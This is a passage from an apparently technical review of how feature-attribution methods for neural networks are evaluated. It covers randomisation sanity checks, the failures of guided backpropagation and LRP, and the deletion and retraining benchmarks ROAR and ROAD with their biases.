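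|---|---|---|---|
| MMBS | 0.057 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.060 | 0.118 |
| Integrated gradients with noisy copies | 0.093 | 0.033 | 0.075 |
| Guided integrated gradients, as published | 0.341 | 0.102 | 0.071 |
| The same with noisy copies | 0.161 | 0.032 | 0.024 |
| Random ranking | 0.537 | 0.160 | 0.514 |

MMBS scored 74% to 81% lower than integrated gradients, but it used much more computation. With 8 groups and 1,024 orders, it took 8,192 gradients per image, against 256 for integrated gradients. A fairer comparison is with integrated gradients using 25 noisy copies, which took 6,400 gradients, and MMBS scored 39% to 69% lower than that. Guided integrated gradients on its own did worse than ordinary integrated gradients on two of the three networks, although a modified version from a software library did slightly better on all three.

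The metric also favours MMBS. A deletion test evaluates images in which some pixels have their original values and others have baseline values, and MMBS computes its attributions from similar mixtures. Schut and colleagues tested the effect of this on ResNet50 by combining five baselines for the attributions with five for the test. MMBS beat integrated gradients in all five cases where the two baselines matched, but in only 12 of the 20 where they differed. For example, with a black baseline for the attributions and white replacement pixels in the test, integrated gradients scored 0.080 and MMBS 0.183.

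## Randomisation tests and the methods that fail them, from 2018

Many variants of integrated gradients aim for cleaner maps, but a clean map is of little use if the method produces much the same map for a network that has learned nothing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by destroying what a network had learned, computing the attributions again and measuring how much they had changed. The test does not require the correct attributions, which nobody knows for a real network. It assumes only that an explanation of a network should change when the network does.

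### Random weights and random labels

One of their two tests randomises the weights:

1. Compute the attribution map of an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

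Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomisation. They also randomised single layers while keeping the trained weights everywhere else, to see how much the map depends on each layer.

The other test randomises the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7. A new network of the same design then trains on the shuffled data until it predicts the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. It can only do this by memorising the labels, and on new images it does no better than guessing. The test compares the method's maps for this network with its maps for a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images. A method that gives similar maps for both networks can't explain anything that depends on how images and labels are related.

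For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 blocks. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, each trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). The label test covered only the small networks. Four measures of similarity went into the comparison:

| Measure | What it compares |
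|---|---|
| Spearman correlation of absolute values | The order of the pixels by strength, ignoring the sign |
| Spearman correlation of signed values | The order from most negative to most positive |
| Structural similarity index (SSIM) | The mean, variance and covariance of the values in small patches |
| Correlation of histograms of gradients | The directions of edges in small cells of the map |

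They used the last two measures only for ImageNet, because these are meant for natural images. To calibrate all four, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and every average was within 0.002 of zero.

### Results by method

The plain gradient and SmoothGrad both changed substantially in both tests. Grad-CAM's maps also changed, and Adebayo and colleagues count it among the methods that pass. That pass is doubtful by SSIM, since on Inception v3 Grad-CAM scored about as high as the methods that fail, perhaps because its maps are coarse and smooth.

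Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same on every network and dataset, whichever layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, failed in the same way. In one example, where a network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones, the guided backpropagation map looked virtually the same when all the network's weights were random. In the label test, the maps changed but still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a user could easily have found them plausible.

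The published result somewhat overstates this failure because a bug in the original code kept the maps of both guided methods identical when the randomisation reached the early layers. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed the bug, but found that guided backpropagation still did not react to a random last layer. A method that ignores the last layer can't explain the prediction, because that layer turns the network's internal features into class scores.

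Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been given random weights. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high for absolute values, but for signed values it fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

### The input factor

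Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the input, and integrated gradients multiplies an average of gradients by the input's difference from the baseline. The input and this difference come from the image, so they don't change when the weights do.

With a zero baseline, every black pixel in an image of a white digit on a black background gets zero attribution from any network. Suppose that a fifth of the pixels are white, all equally bright, and that two networks have unrelated gradients, positive as often as negative. The Spearman correlation of the absolute attributions is still about 0.98, because both maps rank all the white pixels above all the black ones. The correlation of the signed attributions is zero, because each white pixel is equally likely to rank above or below the black ones. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment, multiplying images by random vectors instead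 of gradients. The structure of the image dominated the product, especially when most pixels were zero.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, report that Sundararajan and Taly replied to the criticism in 2018 by testing the signed attributions, and that integrated gradients then passed. The reply is convincing about the attribution values themselves, because a pixel that equals its baseline value should get zero attribution in both a random and a trained network. But a user who looks at a map of absolute values mostly sees the part that comes from the image, and may not notice that the network has changed.

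Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect by computing integrated gradients with and without the factor. Once three layers of an Inception network had random weights, the maps without the factor looked random, while those with it still showed the object. SSIM with the original map was about half as high without the factor as with it.

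They then ran the weight test on BERT, a transformer language model that they had fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of short texts. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long vector, and they summed the attributions over each vector to get one number per token. After randomisation, the typical cosine similarity with the original attributions was close to zero, with or without the factor. They suggest that these vectors have no visible structure like an object's outline, and that positive and negative terms cancel in the sum.

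Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that attributions are more sensitive to the model's weights for text than for images, but much of this contrast may come from the choice of measure. They used SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which accounts for sign, for text. The signed Spearman correlation was close to zero for both. They also averaged over only ten examples of each kind.

Their experiments also show that random weights can make a network's output less smooth, and a sum with a fixed number of steps then approximates the integral less accurately. Some of the change in an integrated gradients map after randomisation may therefore be numerical error.

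### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector is an image-processing routine that highlights sharp changes in brightness. It doesn't use a trained model, so it can't explain one. But Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some saliency maps, especially those of guided backpropagation and its variants. The edges in a photograph often outline the object that determines its class, so a viewer can easily mistake them for the reasons behind the classification.

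They trace part of the resemblance to the design of convolutional networks. A one-dimensional example shows how this works. For each pixel in a row, a filter computes

−(left neighbour) + 0.5·(pixel) + (right neighbour)

The network applies a ReLU to each result and adds them all up. In this row the brightness drops from 5 to 1, and each end continues at the same brightness:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
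|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU active | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The gradient of a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. In a uniform area, these units are all in the same state, so the gradient is 0.5 everywhere except near the edge. This happens without any training of the filter. Visible edges are therefore not enough to reject a method, since the plain gradient also shows them here and it passes both tests.

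### Guided backpropagation reconstructs the image

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that in a network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain.

Their network has one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. For each small patch of the image, guided backpropagation adds up the filters that the patch activates, weighting each by its connection to the class score and dropping those whose connection is negative. Suppose the patches have two pixels and the four filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The patch (1, 0) activates the first two, which add up to (2, 0), twice the patch. The patch (0, 1) activates (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which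 add up to (0, 2). With many random filters, the sum still points along the patch on average, because the filters' components at right angles to the patch cancel. Dropping the negative connections doesn't change this average direction, because the connections are random and unrelated to the filters.

The plain gradient keeps the negative connections, so the active filters are added with random signs and the result is noise. Deconvolution drops the negative connections but also includes filters that the patch didn't activate. All four filters in the example add up to zero, so deconvolution gives noise too. In a network with max-pooling, which passes on only the largest of several neighbouring activations, filters that the patch didn't activate are rarely selected, so deconvolution also recovers the image, though with texture-like artefacts. This would explain why Springenberg and colleagues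 found no recognisable structure when applying deconvolution to the higher layers of a network without pooling.

Accurate reconstruction requires small patches. Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 filters are enough for 3-by-3 colour patches. A fully connected network has to recover the whole image at once, and even with 70,000 hidden units it reconstructed the image less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

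Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters, unlike random ones, leave out parts of the image. For example, many filters in the first layer respond to edges, so patches without edges are lost, and later layers remove more. The result is a partial reconstruction with a clean background. Their argument that this result hardly depends on the class is weaker. It rests partly on two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, whose weights have similar histograms. Units with the same weight histogram can still respond to different things.

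Their experiments are better evidence. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, they computed each method's maps for two randomly chosen classes. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the other two maps hardly changed. Keeping the trained convolutional layers and randomising the fully connected layers above them made almost no difference to guided backpropagation, but randomising an early convolutional layer made its map blurry. So guided backpropagation depends on part of what the network has learned, mostly in its lower layers.

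### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in a wider group of methods that modify backpropagation. Several of these methods use the z⁺ rule, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) that keeps only positive contributions. The rule divides each unit's relevance among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions to it. Moving down one layer therefore multiplies the relevance vector by a matrix without negative entries, and moving down many layers multiplies it by the product of such matrices.

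Sixt and colleagues proved that under mild conditions this product approaches a matrix of rank one, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same vector. Suppose that each layer has two units and uses the matrix with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). Let the explanation of "cat" start at the top with all its relevance on one unit, and the explanation of "dog" with all its relevance on the other:

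| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| 1 | 0.700 and 0.300 | 0.400 and 0.600 |
| 2 | 0.610 and 0.390 | 0.520 and 0.480 |
| 5 | 0.572 and 0.428 | 0.570 and 0.430 |
| 10 | 0.571 and 0.429 | 0.571 and 0.429 |

After ten layers the two explanations are the same to three decimals. The top of the network can still change the overall size of the relevance, but rescaling the map for display removes that difference. Negative entries can prevent this convergence. The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), for example, turns every vector by 45 degrees, so two vectors at right angles stay at right angles through any number of layers.

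The theorem assumes that the matrices approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutions with overlapping filters converge more slowly across the image, and filters that cover a single position mix relevance only within that position.

To measure convergence in real networks, Sixt and colleagues started the backward pass from two random relevance vectors and tracked the cosine similarity between them as they passed back through the layers. They used 200 images, with five random vectors per image, on a small six-layer network and two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For most of the modified methods, the similarity reached at least 0.99. With the z⁺ rule, the median was above 0.999999 even on the six-layer network. They also compared each method's maps for the correct class with its maps for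 a random class. The SSIM between them was very close to 1 for the converging methods and 0.4 to 0.8 for the others.

DeepLIFT did not converge. The version Sixt and colleagues tested also tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but at each linear layer the positive relevance of a unit depends on both the positive and the negative relevance above it. The products therefore don't split into two chains of non-negative matrices. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the rest. LRP with the ε-rule also avoids this convergence, because in a ReLU network it is practically the same as gradient times input. Whether LRP fails therefore depends on the rule used.

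Many users of LRP combine rules, using one for the fully connected layers and another for the convolutions. On VGG-16, such a combination reacted to random weights, but mainly by making whole regions of the map stronger or weaker, while the details within them stayed the same. On ResNet-50, the maps still converged. Other researchers had tried to restore sensitivity to the class by subtracting the map for all other classes from the map for one class, but this leaves only the small difference between two nearly identical maps.

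The theorem doesn't cover guided backpropagation, which sets negative signals to zero and so is not a fixed matrix multiplication. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) attributes the insensitivity of both guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule to an alignment between the attributions and the input that builds up from layer to layer. It predicts that modifying the network will change the map if the modification destroys this alignment.

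### Dependence on the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that a map can stay the same after randomisation because of the task rather than the method. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for the trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network may well respond to it too. Similar maps are therefore weak evidence about the method. ImageNet photographs, which usually show one centred object, may have the same problem.

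They describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network has learned and which images the test uses, so a fair test should average over different tasks. They designed some in which a trained network has to ignore part of what a random network would respond to:

- Half of the digits lack their lower half, and the network has to say whether a digit is complete.
- Some digit images also contain a rectangle or a circle. One network has to name the digit and another has to identify the added shape.
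- Each image consists of two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determines the label.

On these tasks, with both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, the maps for trained networks differed clearly from those for random ones. In the image pairs, both methods highlighted only the photograph that determined the label, although the fine-tuned network classified just 77% of the test pairs correctly.

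These results show that guided backpropagation can depend on the model. They are consistent with Nie and colleagues' finding that the lower layers determine which parts of the image appear in the map, because training on the new tasks may have taught those layers to ignore the irrelevant object. Yona and Greenfeld also compared different networks, whereas Nie and colleagues compared different classes in the same network, and a map can depend on the training and still be insensitive to the class. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence consists of example maps, without similarity scores over a test set.

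Results can also differ with the type of model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both tests from classifiers to object detectors and reports that explanations of one detector, EfficientDet-D0, pass.

### Noise scores best

Binder and colleagues started from the fact that two kinds of test ranked attribution methods differently. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks, they replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions of each image with blurred copies and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test nearly reversed this ranking. Binder and four of his co-authors had helped to introduce LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome, but their main arguments are mathematical and anyone can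 check them.

One argument concerns SSIM. For two patches A and B whose values average zero, the index is

(2σ_AB + c) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + c)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and c is a small constant. Identical patches score 1. Unrelated noise has a covariance of zero and scores almost 0, which counts as the best possible result because it suggests that the map depends entirely on the weights.

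Suppose a method returns the same picture for every network and adds fresh noise each time. If the noise has the same variance as the picture, the covariance between two maps is half of each map's variance, so SSIM is about 0.5. If the noise has nine times the variance, SSIM is about 0.1. The method ignores the network in both cases, but the noisier version gets the better score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so the gradient's low SSIM doesn't show how much of the change comes from the weights.

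### What survives a random top

Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should change only partly when the randomisation starts at the top. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the upper layers can't use it, whether they are trained or random. A faithful method therefore gives the lake no relevance before or after the randomisation. In an experiment with VGG-16, they kept the layers up to the twelfth and randomised the rest. The LRP maps still highlighted faces and the outline of a fish and left out water and grass.

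Strong activations also tend to stay influential under random weights. Suppose two equally large groups of units connect to the next layer through random weights, and one group's activations are at least ten times as strong as the other's. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's has at most about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding it. Regions that strongly activate the last trained layer will therefore probably dominate the map, regardless of the layers above.

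A further reason applies to many modern networks, such as ResNets, whose skip connections carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single late layer of ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones. Since the network still behaved much as before, its explanation should also have changed little.

These objections are strongest when much of the network keeps its trained weights, and much weaker when every layer is random, because no trained features remain. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should respond to a change in the model. They recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether the randomisation had an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

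### Two repairs

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) proposed two changes to the weight test, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) developed them further.

The smooth version of the test averages attributions over many slightly perturbed copies of the input before comparing the maps. This removes much of the noise, so a method can no longer get a good score just for being noisy. But the test then applies to the averaged method, and a user who runs the original method gets different maps.

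The efficient version randomises the whole network at once and compares the map's entropy, a measure of how disordered its values are, before and after. This replaces the similarity measure. A map that depends on learned structure should become more disordered when that structure is gone, while the entropy of pure noise stays the same. Randomising everything at once also avoids choosing an order for the layers and leaves no trained lower layers in place.

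Hedström and colleagues report that both versions make the test more reliable. But a rise in entropy doesn't show that a map depends on the class. Nie and colleagues found that guided backpropagation leaves out the background in a trained VGG-16 and reproduces every detail of the image in one with random weights. The random network's map could therefore have higher entropy, and the method might pass the test even though its maps barely depend on the class.

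### How to read a pass and a fail

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the tests as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. They are far from sufficient, because passing shows that the attributions depend on the weights but doesn't show that they describe the network correctly. Reversing the sign of every gradient gives a method that changes exactly as much as the gradient under randomisation, so it passes just as well, although it presents all evidence for a class as evidence against it. The plain gradient also passes, but it gives zero to a feature whose effect has saturated.

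A method can fail a randomisation test because of the choice of task or similarity measure, so the cause of a failure should be identified before it counts against the method. If the maps agree only in absolute value, as with integrated gradients, comparing signed values shows that they differ. If the image contains a single object, a task with two objects can show whether the method follows what the network has learned. The theorem and the measurements explain why the z⁺ rule fails, and its failure is hard to attribute to the task or similarity measure. If a trained network relies on different parts of the image for two classes, comparing its maps for those classes is also informative and needs no random weights.

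Adebayo and colleagues advise rejecting a method only for tasks that need the information it ignores. For example, a developer who wants to know why a network confused two breeds of dog needs a map that depends on the class. Sixt and colleagues say that low-level features may be enough for detecting Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, because these features already predict the disease and the scans contain no conflicting evidence. The same reasoning may explain how guided backpropagation could do well when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-ranked regions. If a photograph has one main object, blurring it lowers the class score, so a method only has to find that object to do well, even if it would highlight the same pixels for every other class.

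## Deletion tests and retraining, from 2019

A method can pass a randomisation test even if the pixels it ranks highest don't matter to the prediction. A deletion test checks whether they matter by removing them and measuring how far the class score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues tried this in 2016 but distrusted it. Later researchers tried to fix the test, first by retraining the network on images with pixels removed, and then by filling in the removed pixels less noticeably.

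### Removing the most relevant regions

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned pixel removal into a general benchmark. They divide an image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels, rank the squares by attribution and replace them one at a time with random colours, starting with the most relevant. If f is the class score and x⁽ᵏ⁾ the image after k replacements, the result for one image is the average drop over all steps:

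AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ₌₀ᴸ [ f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ]

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", and a higher value is better. If the score goes from 1.0 to 0.7 and then to 0.4, the drops from the starting score are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, and the AOPC is their mean, 0.3.

Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares, about 16% of each image, with random colour in 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored highest, deconvolution came next and the plain gradient came last. All five researchers had helped develop LRP, although the test doesn't use any of LRP's rules. On one dataset, SUN397, the gradient did worse than a random order. The classifier had been trained on a different collection of photographs, and Samek and colleagues suggest that its gradients are less reliable on images unlike those it was trained on. The same objection applies to the test,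 because photographs with 100 randomly coloured squares are also unlike the training images.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, using a ResNet-50 with 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the mean colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information about the class had therefore survived, and most of the fall to 0.5% came from the original network's unfamiliarity with such images.

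Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Compute the attributions for every training and test image with the trained network.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design, from random initial weights, on the modified training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the attribution method.

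Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR on ImageNet, on Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and on Birdsnap (photographs of birds). They compared 18 attribution methods and also tried a reverse version that keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest, which distinguished much less well between methods. This made 540 modified datasets. They trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. Two controls ignored the model: a random ranking and a Sobel filter, which is an edge detector. These are some of the ImageNet accuracies, in per cent:

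| Ranking | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Sobel filter | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| Squared SmoothGrad on the gradient | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad on the gradient | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |
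| Squared SmoothGrad on integrated gradients | 70.76 | 58.34 | 29.41 |
| VarGrad on integrated gradients | 70.87 | 57.49 | 25.25 |

Removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. The same was true of the plain gradient and, nearly always, of guided backpropagation. Hooker and colleagues write that all three did worse than the random ranking at every fraction of pixels removed, but their own figures show guided backpropagation doing slightly better than random at 10% on all three datasets.

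Part of the failure came from ranking pixels from the most positive attribution to the most negative, which treated pixels with large negative attributions as the least important. When Hooker and colleagues ranked by magnitude instead, all three methods did slightly better than random.

Other researchers found the same weakness on CIFAR-10. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports that when integrated gradients, guided backpropagation or Deep SHAP ranked the pixels, accuracy after retraining did not fall until 70% of them had been removed. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) also reports a poor result for integrated gradients and concludes that a method can satisfy the axioms and still fail to find the most important pixels.

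### Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad

Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad use noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, but combine the attributions differently. Let e be the attribution of one pixel in one copy, and take every mean over the copies, of which Hooker and colleagues used 15:

- SmoothGrad: mean(e)
- Squared SmoothGrad: mean(e²)
- VarGrad: mean(e²) − mean(e)², which is the variance of e

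Two made-up pixels with four noisy copies each show the difference:

| Attributions in the four copies | SmoothGrad | Squared SmoothGrad | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Ordinary SmoothGrad did badly. With 90% of the pixels removed on Food 101, the retrained network's accuracy, where lower is better, was 83.14% for SmoothGrad on the gradient, 78.36% for a single gradient map and 68.37% for the random ranking. The squared and variance forms did far better than random on all three datasets. Their results were similar because the mean attribution was usually small compared with the individual values, which makes the two formulas almost the same. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these two forms worked so well, but noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

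A good ROAR score doesn't make VarGrad a good measure of contribution. In a linear model, the gradient is the same in every noisy copy, so VarGrad on the gradient gives every feature zero, whatever the weights, which violates Sensitivity(a). Both forms also discard the sign.

### How redundancy misleads a retrained network

Retraining creates a problem of its own when two features contain the same information. Suppose that the label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, that x₁ and x₂ are both always equal to y, and that x₃ equals y in 80% of cases. The model computes

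F = 3x₁ + x₃

and predicts the sign of F, which is always correct. With a zero baseline, a faithful attribution has magnitudes 3, 0 and 1, so it ranks x₁ first, x₃ second and x₂ last. An unfaithful attribution might rank x₂ second, although the model ignores it. Setting the removed features to zero, their mean, gives these accuracies:

| Features removed | Faithful, original model | Unfaithful, original model | Faithful, retrained | Unfaithful, retrained |
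|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Without retraining, deleting features by the faithful ranking hurts the model's performance more, as it should. The faithful ranking looks worse than the unfaithful one after retraining, because it leaves x₂ in place and the new model learns to use x₂ instead of x₁.

Hooker and colleagues knew that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features is gone, so they recommend removing several different fractions of the features to catch the sudden drop. In the example, this would reveal the redundancy but still favour the wrong ranking. They also recommend that, before retraining, any feature the original model is known to ignore be masked. This would fix the example as it stands. But if the model gave x₂ a small weight, such as 0.5, there would be no ignored feature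 to mask, and the ranking and the retrained accuracies would stay the same.

Their demonstration on artificial data has a related weakness. It uses a least-squares model and 16 features, only four of which contain information about the label. When they removed the 12 uninformative features first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, while a retrained model's accuracy held until they began removing the informative ones. They took this as evidence that only ROAR reveals a bad ranking. But all 16 features in their formula share a noise term, and a least-squares model gives the uninformative features non-zero weights to subtract that noise. The original model therefore does depend on them, just as Schwarzenberg and Castle's noise-subtracting network depends on its second input.

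The two tests therefore measure different things. Removing features without retraining tests the model that made the prediction, but the damage to the image distorts the result. ROAR measures how much information about the label remains in the data. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features.

### The shape of the removed region

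A retrained network can also learn from the location of the removed pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) mentions this as a flaw in ROAR, and Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed how serious it is in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. In one of their examples, a network has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR removes it and leaves a uniform patch in its place. The retrained network only has to find the patch, so its accuracy stays high and the good attribution gets a bad score.

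They analysed the problem with mutual information, written I, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the image after removal. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. On the right, the first term is the class information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask alone. The third is the class information the mask would add for someone who already has the modified image. If the fill is a single recognisable colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the third term is zero and does not offset the class information leaked by the mask.

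To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the black-and-white masks. With masks from integrated gradients averaged by SmoothGrad, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, makes the gaps hard to find. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, weighting the four direct neighbours by 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones by 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours all have brightness 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the pixel gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When several neighbouring pixels are missing, their values depend on one another, so a program solves their equations together. The method then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels as exact averages.

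Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods, all based on integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, under different versions of the test. They removed either the most relevant pixels first or the least relevant first, where a good method should keep accuracy high. The table gives the rank correlation between versions, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones:

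| Versions compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most and least relevant first, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most and least relevant first, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference to the ranking, so they dropped it and called the resulting test ROAD (remove and debias). Testing one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

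The new fill also changed the ranking of the methods. With a fixed colour, the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients was the worst of four variants when the most relevant pixels were removed first and the best when the least relevant were. With the new fill, SmoothGrad ranked first in both removal orders, followed by plain integrated gradients, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had found squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad far ahead on ImageNet. Some of this reversal comes from the dataset, because plain integrated gradients already beat both on CIFAR-10 with a fixed colour when the most relevant pixels were removed first.

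ROAD's agreement across versions is an improvement, but consistent rankings can still be wrong. Rong and colleagues also note that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because one method may be good at finding relevant pixels and another at finding irrelevant ones.

### Blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a bias that ROAD does not remove. They ran ROAR on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, and compared two ways of choosing which pixels to delete without using the model. Removing half the pixels at random left the retrained network with an accuracy of 71.0%, while removing a single random rectangle of the same area left 28.2%. With 90% of the pixels removed, the accuracies were 62.0% and 5.3%. The pixels that remain between scattered gaps are enough to show what was there, but a large rectangle may cover the whole bird.

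A method can therefore improve its score by producing smoother maps. Song and colleagues blurred the maps of several attribution methods before the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model. Yet it lowered accuracy, which counts as an improvement, in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. Across the unprocessed maps, a measure of smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

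They also constructed an extreme case with two independent binary features, where the label equals x₁. One attribution always gives the top rank to the feature the model relies on, which is x₁ for half of the models and x₂ for the other half. A second attribution always ranks x₁ highest, regardless of which feature the model relies on. ROAR scores the second attribution higher because removing x₁ always destroys the information about the label, even though this attribution contains no information about the model.

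This bias may partly explain the success of squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad, since they tended to remove whole objects. It may also have helped Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps did well in the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* itself suggested that smoothness might be the reason, and after smoothing, the maps from its own method, InputIBA, scored as well as Grad-CAM's. Song and colleagues don't recommend abandoning ROAR or ROAD, but they advise researchers to report the smoothness of the maps alongside the scores.

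### Agreement across images and settings

All these results are averages over many images, but a user usually wants to know which map to trust for one image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied checks from psychological testing to this problem. They ranked the attribution methods separately for each image and measured how well the rankings agreed, using Krippendorff's α. This is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if agreement is no better than chance. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

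They compared the gradient, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), Deep SHAP and an edge detector on one network and all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The highest α in any setting was 0.48, partly because the edge detector nearly always came last in that setting. Without the edge detector, α was 0.37, and with random colours instead of the mean colour as the fill, it was 0.13.

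The averages also depended on the settings. When the most relevant pixels were replaced first, gradient times input scored best with the mean colour as the replacement, and Deep SHAP scored best with random colours. When the least relevant pixels were replaced first, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best and gradient times input came last. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives its lowest values to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these with the mean colour removes little that the network needs. A method can therefore score well in this version of the test without using the model.

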